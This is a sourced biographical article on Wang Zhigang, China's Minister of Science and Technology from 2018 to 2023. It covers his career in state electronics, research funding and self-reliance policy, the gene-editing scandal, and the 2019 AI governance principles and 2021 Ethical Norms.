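# Wang Zhigang, China's Minister of Science and Technology from 2018 to 2023

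## Career before he became minister, 1976–2018

Wang Zhigang (born October 1957) is a Chinese electronics engineer who served as Minister of Science and Technology from 19 March 2018 to 24 October 2023, when Yin Hejun replaced him. He worked for almost three decades in state electronics institutes and companies, ending as general manager of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned maker of military and civilian electronics. He then spent seven years as a vice minister. While he was minister, the ministry set up the committee that wrote China's 2019 principles for responsible AI.

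### The ministry and its two top posts

The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) plans and oversees China's national science policy. It also controls large amounts of research funding, as noted by Jia Hepeng, who covered the ministry for the science news site SciDev.Net in 2007. Its leaders therefore have a say in what the state asks of its scientists and which of them get the money to do it.

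A Chinese ministry can have two leaders at once, a minister and a party secretary. The National People's Congress (NPC), the national legislature, or its Standing Committee approves the minister. The party secretary heads the small group of Communist Party members that leads the ministry from within. English versions of Chinese CVs call this post "Secretary of the CPC Leading Group". One person often holds both posts. The ministry's own *Leadership* page gives Yin both titles. It also lists as members of the leading group all the vice ministers, an inspector from the Party's discipline commission, and the president of the National Natural Science Foundation of China, which funds research.

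China's constitution gives a minister overall responsibility for the ministry's work, while the Party's constitution has a leading group discuss and decide major questions in its organisation and manage the officials there. This overlap hardly matters when the minister is also the group's secretary, but it mattered for years in Wang's jobs, first at CETC and then at the ministry, because he held the top post in either the administration or the Party organisation and a deputy's post in the other.

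### From a commune in Anhui to command systems

BMBWF's *Wang Zhigang* (2018), an official CV in the files of Austria's education and science ministry, is the fullest record of his career. It gives the months he started and finished nearly every post. The World Economic Forum's profile, *Wang Zhigang*, lists the same posts and degrees in almost the same words. The two very probably come from one Chinese original, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

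Wang comes from Dingyuan County in Anhui province, eastern China. From January 1976 to October 1978 he worked on Changshan Commune, also in Anhui, as an "educated youth", one of the millions of school-leavers the state sent to live and work in the countryside. In October 1978, soon after China's universities resumed choosing students by examination, he entered the Northwest Institute of Telecommunications Engineering, now Xidian University. He graduated in informatics in July 1982.

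Wang first worked at the 28th Research Institute of the Ministry of Electronic Industry in Nanjing, where he stayed for fourteen years. The institute was probably best known for developing an automated battlefield command system for army divisions. The system was housed in mobile shelters, some of them armoured, with separate shelters for command and communications. The institute also made air traffic control systems, with radars, tower consoles and consoles for compiling flight information, and built a road traffic control system for Nanjing that adjusted in real time to a mixture of cars and bicycles.

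Although these products have different customers, their operators all need reports from many scattered sensors or units in one place, quickly enough to act on them. That fits Wang's specialities, which a biography from IYBSSD 2022, the United Nations' international year of basic sciences, lists as electronic information systems, software and simulation, reliability and systems engineering (making many separately designed parts function as a whole). The institute later became part of CETC. OpenSanctions, a database of sanctions and trade restrictions, marks it as export controlled in its entry *China Electronics Technology Group Corporation No. 28 Institute*.

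Wang's CV lists only his ranks at the institute, so it is not clear which of these systems he worked on. He was deputy director, then deputy chief engineer, then deputy director general. The first post was presumably in one of the institute's departments and the last in the management of the whole institute. By his late thirties he was already as much a manager as an engineer. He joined the Communist Party in December 1986 and sat on the institute's Party committee.

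In October 1996 he became general manager of the state-owned China National Computer Software and Technology Service Corporation, and he also sat on its Party committee. He left in January 1999 to become a vice president of the Academy of Electronics and Information Technology. The academy belonged to the Ministry of Information Industry, which had taken over the old electronics ministry's work in 1998.

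Wang earned a doctorate in management science and engineering from Tsinghua University's School of Economics and Management. BMBWF's CV has no dates for it, but there is no gap between his posts for full-time study, so he most likely did it while working. He also receives a special allowance that the State Council, China's cabinet, pays to selected experts.

### Running CETC, 2002–2011

While at the academy, Wang joined the group that prepared the creation of CETC. He became its deputy general manager in January 2002, before the company's official founding on 1 March. In September 2003 he succeeded Lü Xinkui as general manager and became the company's party secretary. At the same time he became president of the academy, where he had been a vice president, and he held that post until January 2009.

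CETC was an unusual company to manage. The government had formed it from existing research institutes, each with its own specialities. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *A Model Company*, a few had a clear civilian or military focus. The 45th institute seemed to develop consumer electronics almost exclusively, while the 54th concentrated on military and aerospace sensors and communications. Most worked on technologies with both civilian and military uses, such as semiconductors, integrated circuits, nanotechnology or industrial controls. Nearly all the institutes also had commercial subsidiaries and joint ventures.

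So the general manager's main task was to coordinate semi-independent laboratories that had both military and consumer customers. This was decent preparation for leading a science ministry, which also has to steer institutes it does not run day to day. But the experience was narrower than a ministry's work, because CETC's institutes existed to make products that customers had ordered, and a ministry must also fund research with no product in view.

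It is harder to establish how much CETC grew under Wang. Its revenue was about 220 billion yuan in 2018, but he had left seven years earlier.

In October 2008 Wang went from secretary to deputy secretary of CETC's leading Party group. He remained general manager until he left in 2011, so for his last two and a half years there he ran the business without holding the top Party post.

### The oil executive of the same name

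In the same years, another Wang Zhigang was rising through Sinopec, a state company and one of China's biggest oil producers and refiners. He is easy to mistake for the future minister. Sinopec's *Annual Report 2006* gives his age as 49, and the head of CETC was also 49 at the end of that year. Both men graduated in 1982 and later took doctorates, but the details of their careers are entirely different.

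| Period | The future minister | The oil executive |
|---|---|---|
| First degree | Informatics, Northwest Institute of Telecommunications Engineering, July 1982 | Oil production, East China Petroleum Institute, January 1982 |
| Doctorate | Management science and engineering, Tsinghua University | Geology, Chinese Academy of Sciences, September 2003 |
| 2000–2001 | Vice president of the electronics academy | Vice president, then president, of Sinopec's Shengli oilfield company |
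| 2003 | General manager of CETC from September | Vice president of Sinopec from April, head of exploration and production from June |
| 2005–2006 | General manager and party secretary of CETC | Senior vice president of Sinopec from March 2005, director from May 2006 |
| March 2016 | Vice minister and party secretary at MOST | Still a director of Sinopec |

The last row alone is enough to show that the oil executive and the future minister are different men. The annual report that Sinopec (2016) issued in March 2016 lists the oil executive as the director whom an absent colleague had authorised to vote on his behalf at a board meeting. By then the future minister had been at MOST for five years. The oil executive did hold one government title, unrelated to the science ministry. From November 2001 to May 2003 he was honorary deputy director-general of the economic and trade committee in Ningxia,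 a region in north-western China.

The two men's biographies conflict on one point. According to BMBWF's CV, the minister was a member of the Central Commissions for Discipline Inspection elected by the 16th and 17th Party congresses, in 2002 and 2007. The commission investigates corruption and other misconduct among Party members. Chinavitae, an online database of Chinese officials, instead lists the oil executive as a member of the 17th commission.

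The congress elected 127 people to the 17th commission in October 2007, according to China's state news agency, Xinhua (2007). Wikipedia's *17th Central Commission for Discipline Inspection* (2016), which takes its names from the list that Chinese state television carried on the day of the election, includes only one Wang Zhigang. The two biographies therefore cannot both be right about the 17th commission, but the list gives no employers that would show which one is. The official CV is more likely to be right, because it is the government's own account of a serving minister, and the Party would know if he had claimed someone else's seat on its disciplinary body. His membership of the 16th commission also rests on the official CV, which the World Economic Forum's profile repeats.

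### Vice minister under a non-Communist, 2011–2018

Wang moved to MOST as a vice minister and deputy secretary of its leading group in March 2011, according to BMBWF's CV, or in April, according to some other accounts. In July 2012 he became party secretary while remaining a vice minister, and he held both posts until March 2018.

Wang served under Wan Gang, a minister who did not belong to the Communist Party. Wan had spent fifteen years in Germany, where he earned a doctorate in mechanics and worked for the carmaker Audi. In 2000 he became the chief expert of China's electric car programme, and he was president of Tongji University in Shanghai when the NPC's Standing Committee approved him as minister on 27 April 2007. Xinhua's *Wan Gang* (2007), a short profile from that day, described him as the only non-Party minister in the State Council. Others had served in the 1950s but soon lost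 their posts in the "anti-rightist" campaign. Jia described Wan as the first non-Party minister in 35 years.

Wan belonged to the Zhi Gong Party, one of eight small, non-opposition parties that China permits alongside the Communist Party. Jia described them as following the Communist Party's direction and drawing their members mainly from education, culture and science. The hope at the time was that a minister like Wan would draw more scientists into policymaking, and one policy researcher quoted by Jia called the appointment "progress in the Chinese style of democracy". Wan thanked the Communist Party for its trust on the ministry's website.

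The appointment could not put Wan in charge of the Party's side of the ministry, because a leading group consists of Communist Party members and he was not one. From July 2012 Wang headed the group, which decided the ministry's major questions and managed its officials, but in the government hierarchy he was Wan's deputy. This was nearly the reverse of his last years at CETC, when he ran the company but did not hold the senior Party post.

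Wan was not necessarily a figurehead. From March 2008 he was also a vice chairman of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), a national advisory body, a position that ranks above a minister's in state protocol. He also had his own programme, pushing for electric buses at the 2008 Beijing Olympics and for subsidies to developers of electric vehicles, and the press called him the father of China's electric car industry. Some of this happened before Wang arrived, so although it is good evidence that a minister from outside the Party could get things done, it is much weaker evidence of how he and Wang dealt with each other.

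Meanwhile, Wang's own influence was growing. The Party congress elected him to the 18th Central Committee in November 2012, four months after he became party secretary at MOST, and the next congress elected him to the 19th in 2017. Wan could not sit on the committee because he was not a Party member. According to the biography from IYBSSD 2022, Wang was also vice chair of the national leading group for reforming the management of science and technology, and head of its office. Such an office prepares the group's papers and follows up on its decisions, so its head can shape a reform well before the senior members meet to approve it.

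On paper, Wang had more power than Wan over appointments and over anything on which the Party had already taken a position. Wan was formally responsible for the ministry's work and represented it in public. Their job titles do not show who prevailed over a particular budget or programme.

The arrangement ended in March 2018, when Wan stepped down after almost eleven years as minister and Wang succeeded him while remaining secretary. Wang had already led the Party's side of the ministry for more than five years, so the change was smaller for him than it looked from outside.

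## Research funding and technological self-reliance, 2018–2023

Wang inherited a research system that was growing quickly but spent most of its money on developing products. China spent about 1,968 billion yuan on research and development in 2018, calculated from the 2019 total and annual increase reported in the National Bureau of Statistics' *Communiqué on National Expenditures on Science and Technology in 2019* (2020). About one-eighteenth of this went to basic research, which seeks new knowledge without a particular product in mind. Wang's two main priorities as minister were to raise that share and to make China less dependent on foreign technology.

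### Who pays for basic research

At a press conference on 11 March 2019, Wang said that basic research made up 5% of China's R&D spending and that the money came mainly from the central government. According to *Tech minister* (Xia, 2019), local governments and private companies were "rarely involved", whereas in the United States the federal government, local governments and corporations all paid. Wang had rounded down slightly, since CCTV, the state broadcaster, later reported a ministry figure of 120.9 billion yuan for 2019, up 10.9%, which puts 2018 at about 109 billion yuan, or 5.5%.

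The source of the money matters because companies carry out most Chinese research. In 2022 they spent 2,388 billion yuan, almost 78% of the national total, according to Huanqiu's *研发投入首超3万亿元说明什么*, a news report on that year's final statistics. If they had moved 1% of this into basic research, its share of national research spending would have risen by nearly 0.8 percentage points. The central government would have had to spend about 24 billion yuan more on basic research to achieve the same increase.

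In January 2019 Wang promised ways to encourage companies and local governments to support basic research, according to *Nation to step up its basic research* (Zhang, 2019). At the March press conference he said that private companies would get the same treatment as state ones when they applied for projects and research facilities. About 70% of China's roughly 180,000 high-tech enterprises were private, according to *激发创新创造活力* (Xuancheng Science and Technology Bureau, 2019).

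He also wanted scientists to spend less time on forms and expense claims. The state had imposed strict accounting rules on research grants to prevent corruption, but a researcher can't always know in advance what an experiment will need. China Policy's *liberating scientists from bureaucracy with flat-rate system* describes a trial that gave 60 institutes, most of them in basic research, more control over how they spent their grants. The ministry restricted the trial to institutes with sound management, strong results and a good reputation. That was prudent, but the trial could therefore show little about how the system would work at badly run institutes.

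By May 2020 the ministry had a programme called "from 0 to 1" for original discoveries rather than improvements on existing work. It had also approved 13 centres for applied mathematics and begun to reorganise the state key laboratories. Most of this was familiar central planning, although the ministry also said it was steering local governments towards spending more.

In March 2021, Wang told reporters that basic research would rise to around 8% of R&D spending during the 2021–2025 five-year plan, according to the government website gov.cn. He also announced a ten-year plan for basic research. The plan was meant to give scientists stable long-term support, according to *Science and tech reforms priority for new year* (Zhang, 2022).

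### The figures for 2022 and 2025

On 24 February 2023 Wang reported that China had spent 3.09 trillion yuan on R&D in 2022, including 195.1 billion on basic research. The figures appear in Xinhua's *China invests nearly 28.3 bln USD in basic research in 2022* (2023). Total R&D spending was 2.55% of GDP. Basic research received 6.3% of that spending, or about 0.16% of GDP.

His successor, Yin Hejun, gave the equivalent figures for 2025 on 5 March 2026. Total R&D spending had passed 3.92 trillion yuan, or 2.8% of GDP, and nearly 280 billion yuan of it had gone to basic research. Xinhua's *China hits record R&D spending, unveils innovation push through 2030* (2026) gives basic research's share as 7.08%, the first time it had exceeded 7%.

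Both ministers were using preliminary numbers. The final ones come out in the autumn, and they changed the picture slightly each time.

| Year | Figures | Total R&D (billion yuan) | Research intensity | Basic research (billion yuan) | Basic research share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Final | 2,214.4 | 2.23% | 133.6 | 6.0% |
| 2022 | Wang, February 2023 | 3,090 | 2.55% | 195.1 | 6.3% |
| 2022 | Final | 3,078.3 | 2.54%, later 2.56% | 202.4 | 6.57% |
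| 2023 | Final | 3,335.7 | 2.65%, later 2.58% | 225.9 | 6.77% |
| 2025 | Yin, March 2026 | Over 3,920 | 2.8% | Nearly 280 | 7.08% |
| 2025 | Final | 3,928.8 | 2.80% | 283.5 | 7.21% |

Wang had slightly overstated total spending and understated spending on basic research by about 7 billion yuan. The final 2025 figures in the National Bureau of Statistics' *2025年全国科技经费投入统计公报* (2026) are also a little better than Yin's.

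Research intensity is harder to compare across years because it changes whenever statisticians revise GDP. The National Bureau of Statistics' *Communiqué on National Expenditures on Science and Technology in 2023* (2024) raised the 2022 figure to 2.56%. The bureau's *Communiqué on National Expenditures on Science and Technology in 2024* (2025) cut the 2023 figure from 2.65% to 2.58%. The spending total for 2023 had not changed, so the GDP estimate must have risen by almost 3%. If the GDP estimate for 2022 was too low by a similar proportion, intensity that year was about 2.5%, and the increase by 2025 was closer to 0.3 percentage points than 0.24.

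Basic research's share of R&D spending, which doesn't depend on GDP, rose from about 5.5% in 2018 to 6.77% in 2023, the year Wang left office. Spending on basic research roughly doubled over the same period, before adjusting for inflation. This was progress on the problem he described in 2019.

But China missed his 8% target. The 2025 share was 7.21%, about 31 billion yuan short. Wang had been out of office for two years by then, but the target was already in trouble when he left. The share had grown by only 0.2 percentage points in 2023 and needed to grow another 1.2 in the next two years. China also met an older target, to push research intensity above 2.5% by 2020, two years late. Peng noted in the *South China Morning Post* that the official ratio for 2022 was 2.54%, up 0.11 points on 2021.

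There is less evidence on whether the money now comes from more places. In March 2026, the head of the agency that supervises China's central state companies said they had spent 102.4 billion yuan on basic research in 2025 (Yang and Chen, 2026, *首场部长通道 纵论发展向新向优*). This figure probably shouldn't be compared with the national total, because the agency may count as basic research some work that the statisticians would class as applied. Taken at face value, it would be 36% of the total, a huge change from 2019. The companies also belong to the central government, so their spending widens the funding base less than the same sum from private firms or provinces would.

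### Self-reliance and the American restrictions

In Chinese policy, self-reliance means being able to develop key technologies without depending on foreign suppliers. The idea is much older than Wang's tenure, but it became urgent within weeks of his appointment. In April 2018 the US government barred ZTE, a partly state-owned maker of telecommunications equipment, from buying essential American semiconductors because ZTE had broken an agreement over earlier sanctions violations. The ban threatened the company's survival. In May 2019 the US placed Huawei, another big Chinese telecommunications company, on a list that restricts what suppliers may sell it.

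*Driven to Self-Reliance* (Tan, Dallas and colleagues, 2025) tested whether American actions caused China's turn away from foreign technology. It tracked terms such as "self-reliance" and "chokepoint" (a technology that foreign suppliers could cut off) in 482,220 articles about technology and innovation that official Chinese newspapers published between 2005 and 2021. Use of these terms jumped in April 2018 and spiked again after the Huawei listing. Before 2018, only specialist security newspapers had given the subject much coverage. Afterwards it spread to general, economic and industrial papers, and to high-level laws and policy documents.

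The main rival explanation is that Xi Jinping, who became Party leader in late 2012, wanted a more closed system anyway. Tan and colleagues found no immediate change in the newspapers after Xi took power. In March 2013 he was still urging scientists to use foreign as well as domestic resources. He turned to information security in his speeches that August, two months after newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's leaked documents about American surveillance.

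This is good evidence about timing but weaker evidence that China would have stayed open without the shocks, because a national innovation policy from 2016 already aimed to end foreign control over critical core technologies. The restrictions of 2018 and 2019 most likely made it broader and more urgent.

Wang is also hard to judge because he took office the month before the ZTE ban. His ministry's newspaper, *Science and Technology Daily*, had written far more about international cooperation than about decoupling, but from 2018 it sometimes wrote more about decoupling. The ban explains this change better than Wang's appointment does, because newspapers that answered to other parts of the state changed at the same time. Wang did help to spread the new line. Tan and colleagues cite a 2018 document from the science and technology Party leadership group, presumably the one Wang headed at the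 ministry, that called for "independent and controllable" industrial technology.

By 2021 self-reliance was at the top of the national plan. In an interview that year Wang called it a pillar of China's development strategy, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Sci-Tech Self-reliance and Self-strengthening Promote International Cooperation* (2021). He also used it to argue for basic research, which he had called "pivotal" for self-reliance that March. The reasoning is that a country that only improves on foreign discoveries will continue to depend on foreign researchers.

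### The 2022 conference and the three-year reform

Wang gave the main report at the national science and technology conference on 6 January 2022. Ministry staff, provincial science officials, and representatives of other ministries and the military's equipment and science departments attended, mostly by video. CSET's *2022 Nationwide S&T Work Conference Convened in Beijing* (2022), a translation of the ministry's account, describes faster progress towards self-reliance as the goal for the year and a three-year reform of how the state manages science as the main means of achieving it. The ministry had finished writing the ten-year plan for basic research in 2021 and now had to carry it out.

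Part of the reform changed who could work on a problem. Under one scheme, the government announced a technology it wanted, anyone could try to develop it, and whoever succeeded won the award. Another, which officials called a "horse race", set several teams on the same task. The ministry was also giving chief scientists more responsibility and setting up projects for young researchers. Forty institutions were testing rules that let scientists own their results or use them for a long period.

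The reform also promoted what Chinese officials call the "whole-of-nation system", in which the state directs companies, laboratories and government bodies towards the same few technologies. Wang had already listed it second among eleven tasks for 2021, after the national laboratories and before the ten-year plan, according to 科技导报's *2021年全国科技工作会议在北京召开* (2021).

The conference called for more research resources to go to companies and supported leading firms in forming research consortia. Companies already did most of the country's R&D, so the main change was letting them lead projects. Their share of R&D spending stayed almost the same, at 77.6% in 2022 and 77.4% in 2025.

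Some of these policies conflicted with each other. Prizes and races work well when the state can describe what it wants, such as a particular chip or machine tool, but much less well for basic research, where nobody knows what the result will be. The urgent need to replace foreign products also makes it tempting to fund development first. Experimental development, which turns existing knowledge into new or better products, accounted for 82.1% of all R&D spending in 2022 and still 81.5% in 2025.

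### Cooperation with other countries

In the 2021 interview, Wang denied that self-reliance meant isolation, saying that self-reliance and openness "do not contradict" each other and that China's innovation would never take place "behind closed doors". Part of his argument was that a country that can develop its own technology can cooperate as an equal, because its partners can't threaten to cut it off. He made a similar case to the United Nations in May 2023 in his *Written Statement at the Eighth Multi-stakeholder Forum on Science, Technology and Innovation*, calling for open cooperation based on "equality and mutual benefit".

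China's international scientific cooperation had some substance. The country became a member of the Square Kilometre Array, an international radio telescope project, and its scientists worked on the ITER fusion reactor. According to Xinhua's *China to strengthen international sci-tech cooperation* (2023), the ministry also set up a pilot fund for foreign scientists to lead or join Chinese research programmes. By then, China had scientific ties with more than 160 countries and regions, and 116 agreements with other governments. The number of agreements had reached 120 by September 2026, according to Liu's *保持全球前十 全球创新指数折射中国创新活力* (2026). Such counts are weak evidence of cooperation, since an agreement can lead to a large joint programme or to almost nothing.

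Self-reliance and international cooperation conflict little in astronomy, fusion or climate research, where countries share costs and no one is trying to replace a supplier. They conflict much more in semiconductors, where self-reliance is meant to end the need for foreign companies, which gives those companies less reason to share what they know. China would also lose something, because closed technology systems tend to be less innovative, as Tan and colleagues point out. However, Wang could not have avoided this simply by being more welcoming, because American restrictions had already closed off some of the cooperation he might have wanted.

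The official priorities suggest that self-reliance mattered more than international cooperation. Expanding cooperation came last among both the seven areas of focus and the ten tasks at the 2022 conference. In the newspapers that Tan and colleagues studied, the use of terms for international cooperation also stopped growing after 2018 and then fell.

### Innovation rankings and other claimed results

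Science and Technology Daily's *Sci-tech Innovation Forges Ahead in New Era* (2023) summarised the decade of results that Wang's ministry presented at the February 2023 press conference. The most prominent was China's rise in the Global Innovation Index from 34th place in 2012 to 11th in 2022. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, publishes this annual ranking of countries' innovation capacity and output.

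Most of China's rise in the ranking came before Wang could have affected it as minister. China was 29th in 2015 and 17th in 2018, the year he took office, and had by then gained 17 of the 23 places. It was 14th in 2020, meeting the government's target of a top-15 place by that year, then 12th in 2021 and 11th in 2022, according to Xinhua's *China on threshold of top 10 most innovative economies* (2022). Wang had been the ministry's party secretary since 2012, so he had some part in the earlier gains, but he was one senior official among many. The later gains may also have been harder to make, because the countries near the top are stronger.

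WIPO's *Global Innovation Index 2022* (2022) warns that comparing ranks from year to year "requires cautious interpretation". A country can move up because another has slipped, for instance. China's standing relative to its income is more informative. *China Jumps to 11th Overall in 2022 Global Innovation Index* (2022), from the American technology policy think tank ITIF, noted that China exceeded the score predicted by its GDP per person by more than any other country. Its strengths were its creative, knowledge and technology outputs, and its biggest weakness was its institutions. China has kept its position since Wang left, ranking 10th in both 2025 and 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China Retains 10th Spot in WIPO Ranking of World's Most Innovative Economies* (2026).

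The ministry's count of high-tech enterprises rose even faster, from 39,000 to 400,000 in the same decade. Companies with this official status pay a lower tax rate, so they have a reason to apply for it whether or not their research has improved. The spending figures are better evidence of effort, though they don't show what the money achieved. Wang also reported that China produced 27.3% of the world's highly cited papers in 2022. That share is closer to a measure of results, but Chinese scientists are now numerous enough that they can raise it by citing one another.

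Wang was not personally responsible for most of this, because the Party leadership sets the policies that a minister carries out. He said as much in March 2023, when he described the new emphasis on basic research as "a new understanding" on the Party's part, according to Zhang (2023), in *China's 'two sessions' 2023*. The ten-year plan and the three-year reform appeared in the government's annual work report for 2022, and the flat-rate grants in the one for 2019. The ministry had more say over the details, such as which institutes could try the new grants and what conditions they had to meet.

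## Research ethics and artificial intelligence, 2018–2023

In November 2018, eight months after Wang became minister, the Shenzhen biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos to try to make them immune to HIV. Doctors already had safer ways to stop a father from infecting his children, and a mistake in an embryo's genes can pass to later generations. The scandal shifted the ministry's attention from scientific achievement to research ethics.

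Within days, vice minister Xu Nanping said on state television that the work was illegal and unacceptable, and that the ministry had demanded that everyone involved stop their research. The science and health ministries had barred such work in 2003, in guidelines that told scientists not to implant research embryos in a womb, but the guidelines set no penalty. In December 2019, a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

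Wang condemned such research on 8 March 2019, at the annual session of the NPC, and said that the ministry had a "clear position" on ethics. He also condemned scientists who falsify their research, according to Chen (2019), in *Chinese science minister warns scientists not to overstep ethical bounds*. Misconduct was already in the news because the actor Zhai Tianlin had plagiarised parts of his doctoral work. On 11 March, Wang promised more laws and regulations on both ethics and academic integrity, as Zhang (2019) reported in *Ministry*. At the press conference, he said he wanted science to have more people who respected the rules and fewer who ignored the law for fame, gain or even "personal feeling", according to the Chinese wording in *研工参考* (2019), a Northwest University digest for graduate students.

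In the same digest, Bai Chunli, then president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argued more sharply that ethics and self-restraint would always leave room for people who meant to evade them, and that a ministry's own regulations were too weak a basis for control. He wanted a biotechnology safety law from the NPC, or at least regulations from the State Council, and he asked how an ethics committee's opinion could be made binding. He also opposed treating all gene editing as high-risk, because editing cells that patients can't pass on to their children is accepted practice abroad.

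The government tightened the law on gene editing. In February 2019 it published draft rules for gene editing and other "high-risk" biomedical technologies, according to ASCP's *China Reveals Proposed Regulations On Gene-Editing, Other “High-Risk” Biomedical Technologies* (2019), a summary of an Associated Press report. Since March 2021, implanting a gene-edited embryo has been a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison. To address misconduct, the ministry relied more on codes of behaviour. Its supervision department published a practical guide to responsible research in December 2023, two months after Wang left office. The guide has 11 parts and covers researchers, their institutions, funders, scientific societies and journals, according to the Ministry of Science and Technology's *关于《负责任研究行为规范指引（2023）》的解读* (2023).

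### The science-ethics guidelines

In 2021 the ministry drafted ethics guidelines for all of science. CSET's *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2021), a translation of the draft, describes ethics reviews for research that could endanger human life, social stability, privacy or the environment, and gives less attention to animal welfare. Ethics was to come first and apply throughout a project. The draft also lists self-reliance among its purposes, so the ministry evidently considered ethics compatible with technological ambition.

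The general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued the final version in March 2022. It closely resembled the draft, but its title had changed from "Guiding Opinions" to "Opinions", which CSET calls a downgrade in authority. The change probably mattered little in practice, because both issuing offices outrank any ministry. Under the final text, organisations in the life sciences, medicine and AI were to set up ethics committees if their research touched sensitive areas. The document set out policy, but officials had yet to write the rules for applying it.

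### "Too aggressive"

Wang began speaking about AI and ethics well before those guidelines. According to *Expanded intl cooperation on AI research coming* (Zhang, 2019), he told reporters on 8 March 2019 that AI was "not just confined to the lab" and was developing faster than laws, ethics and public governance. His main example was privacy. He promised research towards new laws and said China would work with other countries on both the technology and its social problems.

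Wang may not have used the phrase "too aggressive" at the press conference on 11 March, although CGTN, the state's English-language broadcaster, put it in quotation marks in the headline of Xia's report. In the report itself, Xia only paraphrases Wang as adding that the pace of development might be too aggressive. Xia directly quotes a milder remark, that AI in China was "ahead of moral and legal progression". Nothing like "too aggressive" appears in China Daily's account of the press conference or in the Chinese summaries from Northwest University and the Xuancheng Science and Technology Bureau.

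The two versions call for different policies. A government can write laws faster if AI is ahead of the law, but it should slow AI down if the technology itself is moving too aggressively. Wang proposed only faster lawmaking, and two months later he asked for breakthroughs in basic AI theory and wider use of AI in industry.

### The committee and its eight principles

In its 2017 AI plan, the State Council had already promised an initial set of laws, regulations and ethical norms by 2025. The ministry led work on the plan, so it would have had to produce something like this under any minister. In February or March 2019 (accounts differ), it set up the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee, here called the AI governance committee. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2019) gives March.

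Xue Lan, a professor of public policy at Tsinghua University, chaired the committee, and he still held the post in 2026, according to Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (2026). The seven members included Zeng Yi, who studies AI and its ethics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and executives from the online retailer JD.com and the facial recognition company Megvii.

On 16 May Wang told the World Intelligence Congress, a large AI conference in Tianjin, that the committee was drafting a governance code. He asked the audience to take a "rational attitude and cautiously positive view" of AI. *President stresses AI's role in growth* (Yang, Fan and Ouyang, 2019) reports that he also wanted more international cooperation on laws, ethical norms and international rules. His predecessor, Wan Gang, told the congress that China was at an early stage in studying the ethics of AI and should explore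 an approach based on Chinese culture.

The committee published its Governance Principles on 17 June 2019. CGTN's *China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (2019) lists all eight. They call for AI that is friendly to people, fair, inclusive, respectful of privacy, and safe and controllable. They also call for shared responsibility, open cooperation and "agile" governance, which means finding and dealing with risks as the technology develops. Each principle is a short paragraph of aims. The committee wrote the principles, and it is unclear how much Wang influenced the wording.

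DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) gives the full text in English. Under the fifth principle, AI systems should "continuously improve" their transparency, explainability, reliability and controllability, and "gradually" become possible to audit, supervise and trace. Developers should make them robust and hard to tamper with, and China should build the ability to assess their safety. But the committee did not define controllability or set a minimum level of it, so a company could make its systems a little more controllable each year and still release one that it could not reliably stop.

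The sixth principle divides responsibility among developers, users and the people whom AI serves. Under it, everyone involved should obey the law, and those who apply AI should tell people about possible risks. Sharing responsibility so widely makes it easy for each party to blame another. The committee saw this problem and asked for an accountability mechanism to settle who is responsible for what, but left its design to others.

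The most unusual sentence is the last one of the eighth principle, which calls for continued research into the potential risks of more advanced AI, so that AI always develops in a beneficial direction. DigiChina translates this direction as "beneficial to society", but the Chinese text uses 人类, "humanity" (National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee, 2019). The Chinese also refers explicitly to future AI. Both details bring the sentence closer to the worry that very capable systems could threaten people in general. However, it calls only for study and foresight, and does not require anyone to delay a system.

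*Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a 2021 analysis by MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, calls the principles the most official statement of China's approach to AI ethics up to then. It warns against reading familiar terms in a Western sense. The first principle mentions both human rights and "societal security", which MERICS takes to mean stability as the Communist Party defines it. The Chinese state was using AI for mass surveillance and ethnic profiling at the time. MERICS finds a large gap between principles and practice, but does not dismiss the concern for ethics as fake.

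Megvii illustrates that gap. It was one of the few Chinese companies to create an internal AI ethics committee, which was supposed to investigate problems and advise the board. Yet one of the foreign members the company listed told MERICS, or an earlier source that it cites, that he had never joined. Xue was more positive in June 2020, saying that more AI companies had written internal policies based on the principles but needed to do more, especially about privacy (Dou, 2020, *China's AI Principles Have Met With Initial Success, National Committee's Head Says*). Company policies are fairly weak evidence of success, since writing one takes little effort.

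### What the Ethical Norms added

On 25 September 2021 the committee published a more detailed code, the Ethical Norms. CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) translates its opening articles. The code sets six basic requirements for everyone and 18 specific ones for managing, developing, supplying and using AI.

The code covers officials as well as companies, because "managing" includes writing policy, allocating resources and supervising others. It also covers ordinary customers, since "using" includes buying and operating AI products.

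The biggest advance in the Ethical Norms was on control. The 2019 principles had treated controllability as a quality that engineers should improve. The Norms also gave people the right to refuse an AI service and to withdraw from an interaction or shut down a system at any time, and they required that AI always remain under human control.

A requirement that people be able to stop an AI system is much easier to test than one to "continuously improve", because the test has a yes-or-no answer. It is also harder to meet than it looks. A customer can close a chatbot, but someone whose application an AI system has rejected may have no way to withdraw from the decision, and only the operator can shut down the whole system.

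Under the code, humans are ultimately responsible, and nobody may avoid an investigation. Providers should offer alternatives where necessary to vulnerable people, such as those who can't use an AI service. The basic requirements also include neither underestimating nor exaggerating ethical risks.

However, CSET points out that the code does not specify how anyone would enforce it and mentions no punishments. Bai had described this weakness in 2019. A company that built a system without a way to stop it would violate the Ethical Norms but face no penalty under them.

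### Wang on ChatGPT

OpenAI, an American company, released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. A Reuters journalist asked about it at the ministry's press conference on 24 February 2023. Chen Jiachang, the head of the ministry's high-tech department, answered before Wang and at much greater length. He said that large language models already had some features of general AI, and promised both support for the industry and a system of governance to keep AI secure and controllable.

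In further remarks included in Pekingnology's *Chinese views on ChatGPT and Baidu's upcoming alternative*, Wang described ChatGPT as a large model that combined data, algorithms and computing power well. On ethics, he said that China had taken "corresponding measures" for every new technology, including AI, to get the benefits without the harm, but he did not name any of the measures.

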